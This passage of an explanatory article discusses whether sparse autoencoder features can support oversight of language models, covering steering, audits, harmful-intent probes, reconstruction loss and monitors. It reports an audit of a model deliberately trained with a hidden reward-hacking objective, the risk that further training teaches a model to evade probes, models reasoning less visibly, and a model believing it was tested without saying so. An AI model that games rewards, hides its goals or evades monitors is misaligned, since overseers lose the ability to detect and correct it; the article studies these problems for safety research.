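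Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this result underrates SAEs because it depended on poorly chosen features. When they used labelled data to select and relabel features, the same kind of dictionary steered almost as well as LoRA, a common method of adjusting a model by training a small number of extra weights. Dictionaries can therefore contain useful directions that automatic labels fail to identify. This is encouraging for steering, but an overseer who relies on those labels could miss the directions.

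They also present evidence that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering with interpretable features, although an earlier study had suggested otherwise. Here, as in AlignSAE, human labels improved the match between a feature and its concept, and a sparser code may not have been necessary.

### Where sparse features have helped

Smith and colleagues remain hopeful about one use for SAEs, investigating unexplained behaviour. They cite a 2025 audit in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, then asked four teams who knew nothing about this hidden objective to find out what was wrong with the trained model. Three teams discovered the objective, using SAE features, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data.

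The audit shows that sparse features can contribute to a real investigation, but not how much, because the successful teams used several methods. The training data also included documents describing the reward model's flaws, so there was explicit text to find.

In Google DeepMind's harmful-intent project, Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated their harmful and harmless prompts. One of the best responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed the data before running the final comparison, in which a linear probe beat the SAE. The fix also improved the probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. Smith and colleagues suspect that simpler methods could have found the same flaw, as Kantamneni and colleagues reported.

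Anthropic uses sparse features in a similar way. According to *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers usually start with a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly and look for important features that were active in it, such as ones for distress or for suspecting a test. They can use those features to search other conversations or trace how the behaviour came about. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the public report on that model's abilities and risks, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features.

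Even so, the number of activations is a problem. If 100 features are active per token, a 500-token answer produces 50,000 activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Three researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the model's activity over a whole conversational turn and fitted an SAE to the averages, which would reduce the 50,000 activations to 100.

In one test conversation, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Another language model, asked which set of features described a turn more completely, chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95%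 using the ordinary ones, because averaging loses specific details. An overseer might use the averaged features to notice a problem and the ordinary ones to work out what happened.

In all these cases, people used features as leads and then checked them by other means. A feature used this way doesn't have to match the human concept nearly as closely as one used as an alarm, because a feature that misses 70% of cases can still help someone find the right conversation.

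### What the reconstruction leaves out

An overseer who reads a dictionary sees only the part of the model's activity that the dictionary reconstructs. To judge how much is missing, researchers often replace the activity with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The usual way of reporting this drop can make it look small.

Suppose a model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers set the activity at one layer to zero, and is 2.5 when they replace that activity with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has "recovered" 95% of the difference, but zeroing out a layer is so drastic that almost any reconstruction would score well by comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because making a small improvement to an already good model takes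 enormous amounts of computing power.

Bushnaq therefore prefers a measure like the one the OpenAI team used for GPT-4, which is how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs only as well as the one with the SAE inserted. For the best SAEs of the time, this was usually less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power used to train the original model, and tracing a behaviour through several layers could require several SAEs at once. Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's work on GPT-4, agreed that this is a better way to measure the loss. Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to convert the loss into computing power accurately, and thought that SAEs could still be useful.

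Bushnaq also notes that a dictionary might capture only half or a tenth of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. A rare feature contributes little to any average. If a sign of deception appears on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance there, leaving it out of the dictionary lowers the share of variance explained by about 0.0005 percentage points. Nobody would notice this in the overall score, and training would put little pressure on the dictionary to include the feature.

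Smith and colleagues measured such a loss for harmful intent. They trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, which shows whether the information survived, however it was spread across features. The score dropped by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, from almost perfect to about 0.95. The reconstruction had lost some of the information that the original probe relied on to recognise harm in new forms.

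A dictionary can also contain important information in a form that is hard to read. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a few features do all the reconstruction and the rest each respond to one pair of words. If there were 800 of the first kind and 9,200 of the second, 92% of the features would have clear labels, yet an overseer who read those labels would learn almost nothing about the model. Real SAEs are not this bad, but top-k and JumpReLU versions do have features that fire on a large share of tokens and often make no sense to people. Smith and colleagues found that an extra penalty on such features removed most of them with only a small loss of accuracy. They also recommend giving common features more weight when scoring a dictionary's interpretability.

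### Whether a larger vocabulary is harmless

Even if the dictionaries improved until they left almost nothing out, many of the features might still be foreign to people. Some researchers think this would not matter much, because language models learned from human text and their dictionaries contain many concepts that people recognise. If a model has all our concepts and some others, it can still understand what we want, just as a doctor can understand a patient who knows no medical terms.

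The argument works for giving instructions, where the model has to understand the person, but oversight requires the person to understand the model. A patient may be unable to tell whether a doctor has made a mistake, even if the doctor understands the patient perfectly.

The size of the shared part can also be misleading. If people understood 90% of a model's features and each decision depended on ten features chosen at random, they would understand all ten in only about 35% of decisions. Real decisions do not use features at random, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Even if a dictionary is full of landmarks, animals and emotions, people may not share the concepts that matter for controlling the model, including the risky ones.

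A defender can reply that dangerous plans should leave traces in the concepts that models share with people. To mislead someone, for instance, a model probably has to represent what that person believes, and people have the concept of belief. The chess experiment partly supports this, since at least one of AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans combined ideas that grandmasters already knew. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, there should also be fewer wholly foreign concepts. But the reply may hold less well for more capable models, because their concepts may be further from ours.

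The traces also might not last, because further training could teach a model to avoid activating a probe or an alarm based on a sparse feature. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed to detect people misusing their models, and calls such probes a practical, deployed part of safety systems at leading companies. These systems guard against misuse by users and do not address this problem.

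### From full decomposition to translation

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into understandable parts and explain how those parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

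The need for monitors that look inside a model is growing. Overseers now rely heavily on models' written reasoning, which Lindsey warns may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

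Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring the results. Its disappointing experience with SAEs was one of several reasons. Two of the teams that had put the most work into sparse dictionaries no longer treat a complete decomposition as their main goal.

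Linear probes and written explanations, the two tools now closest to everyday oversight, do not depend on sparsity. A linear probe can use all of a model's activity, and a written explanation can describe a purpose that a dictionary would spread across many features. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used written explanations to find cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, written explanations have to meet the same requirements as features. Some of their statements are false, and an overseer still has to know how often they miss deception that is present.

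Sparse dictionaries still have one advantage over probes, because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Written explanations share this advantage, so an overseer might use both and treat agreement between them as a reason to investigate. If a discovery needs continuous monitoring, the overseer could then train and test a probe for it on labelled cases.

Even this role for dictionaries is disputed. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly. In a preliminary survey of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata looked separately at the positive and negative sides of each neuron. About 90% of these sides had one main job, often with related offshoots. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.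 Another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% remained unexplained.

If this holds up, overseers could avoid the errors that a fitted dictionary adds. But Cammarata's percentages depend on the cutoff below which an activation is ignored, and they describe what a neuron responds to when it is active. They don't measure how often the *Titanic* neuron stays inactive on text about the *Titanic*, which an overseer would need to know before using the neuron as an alarm.
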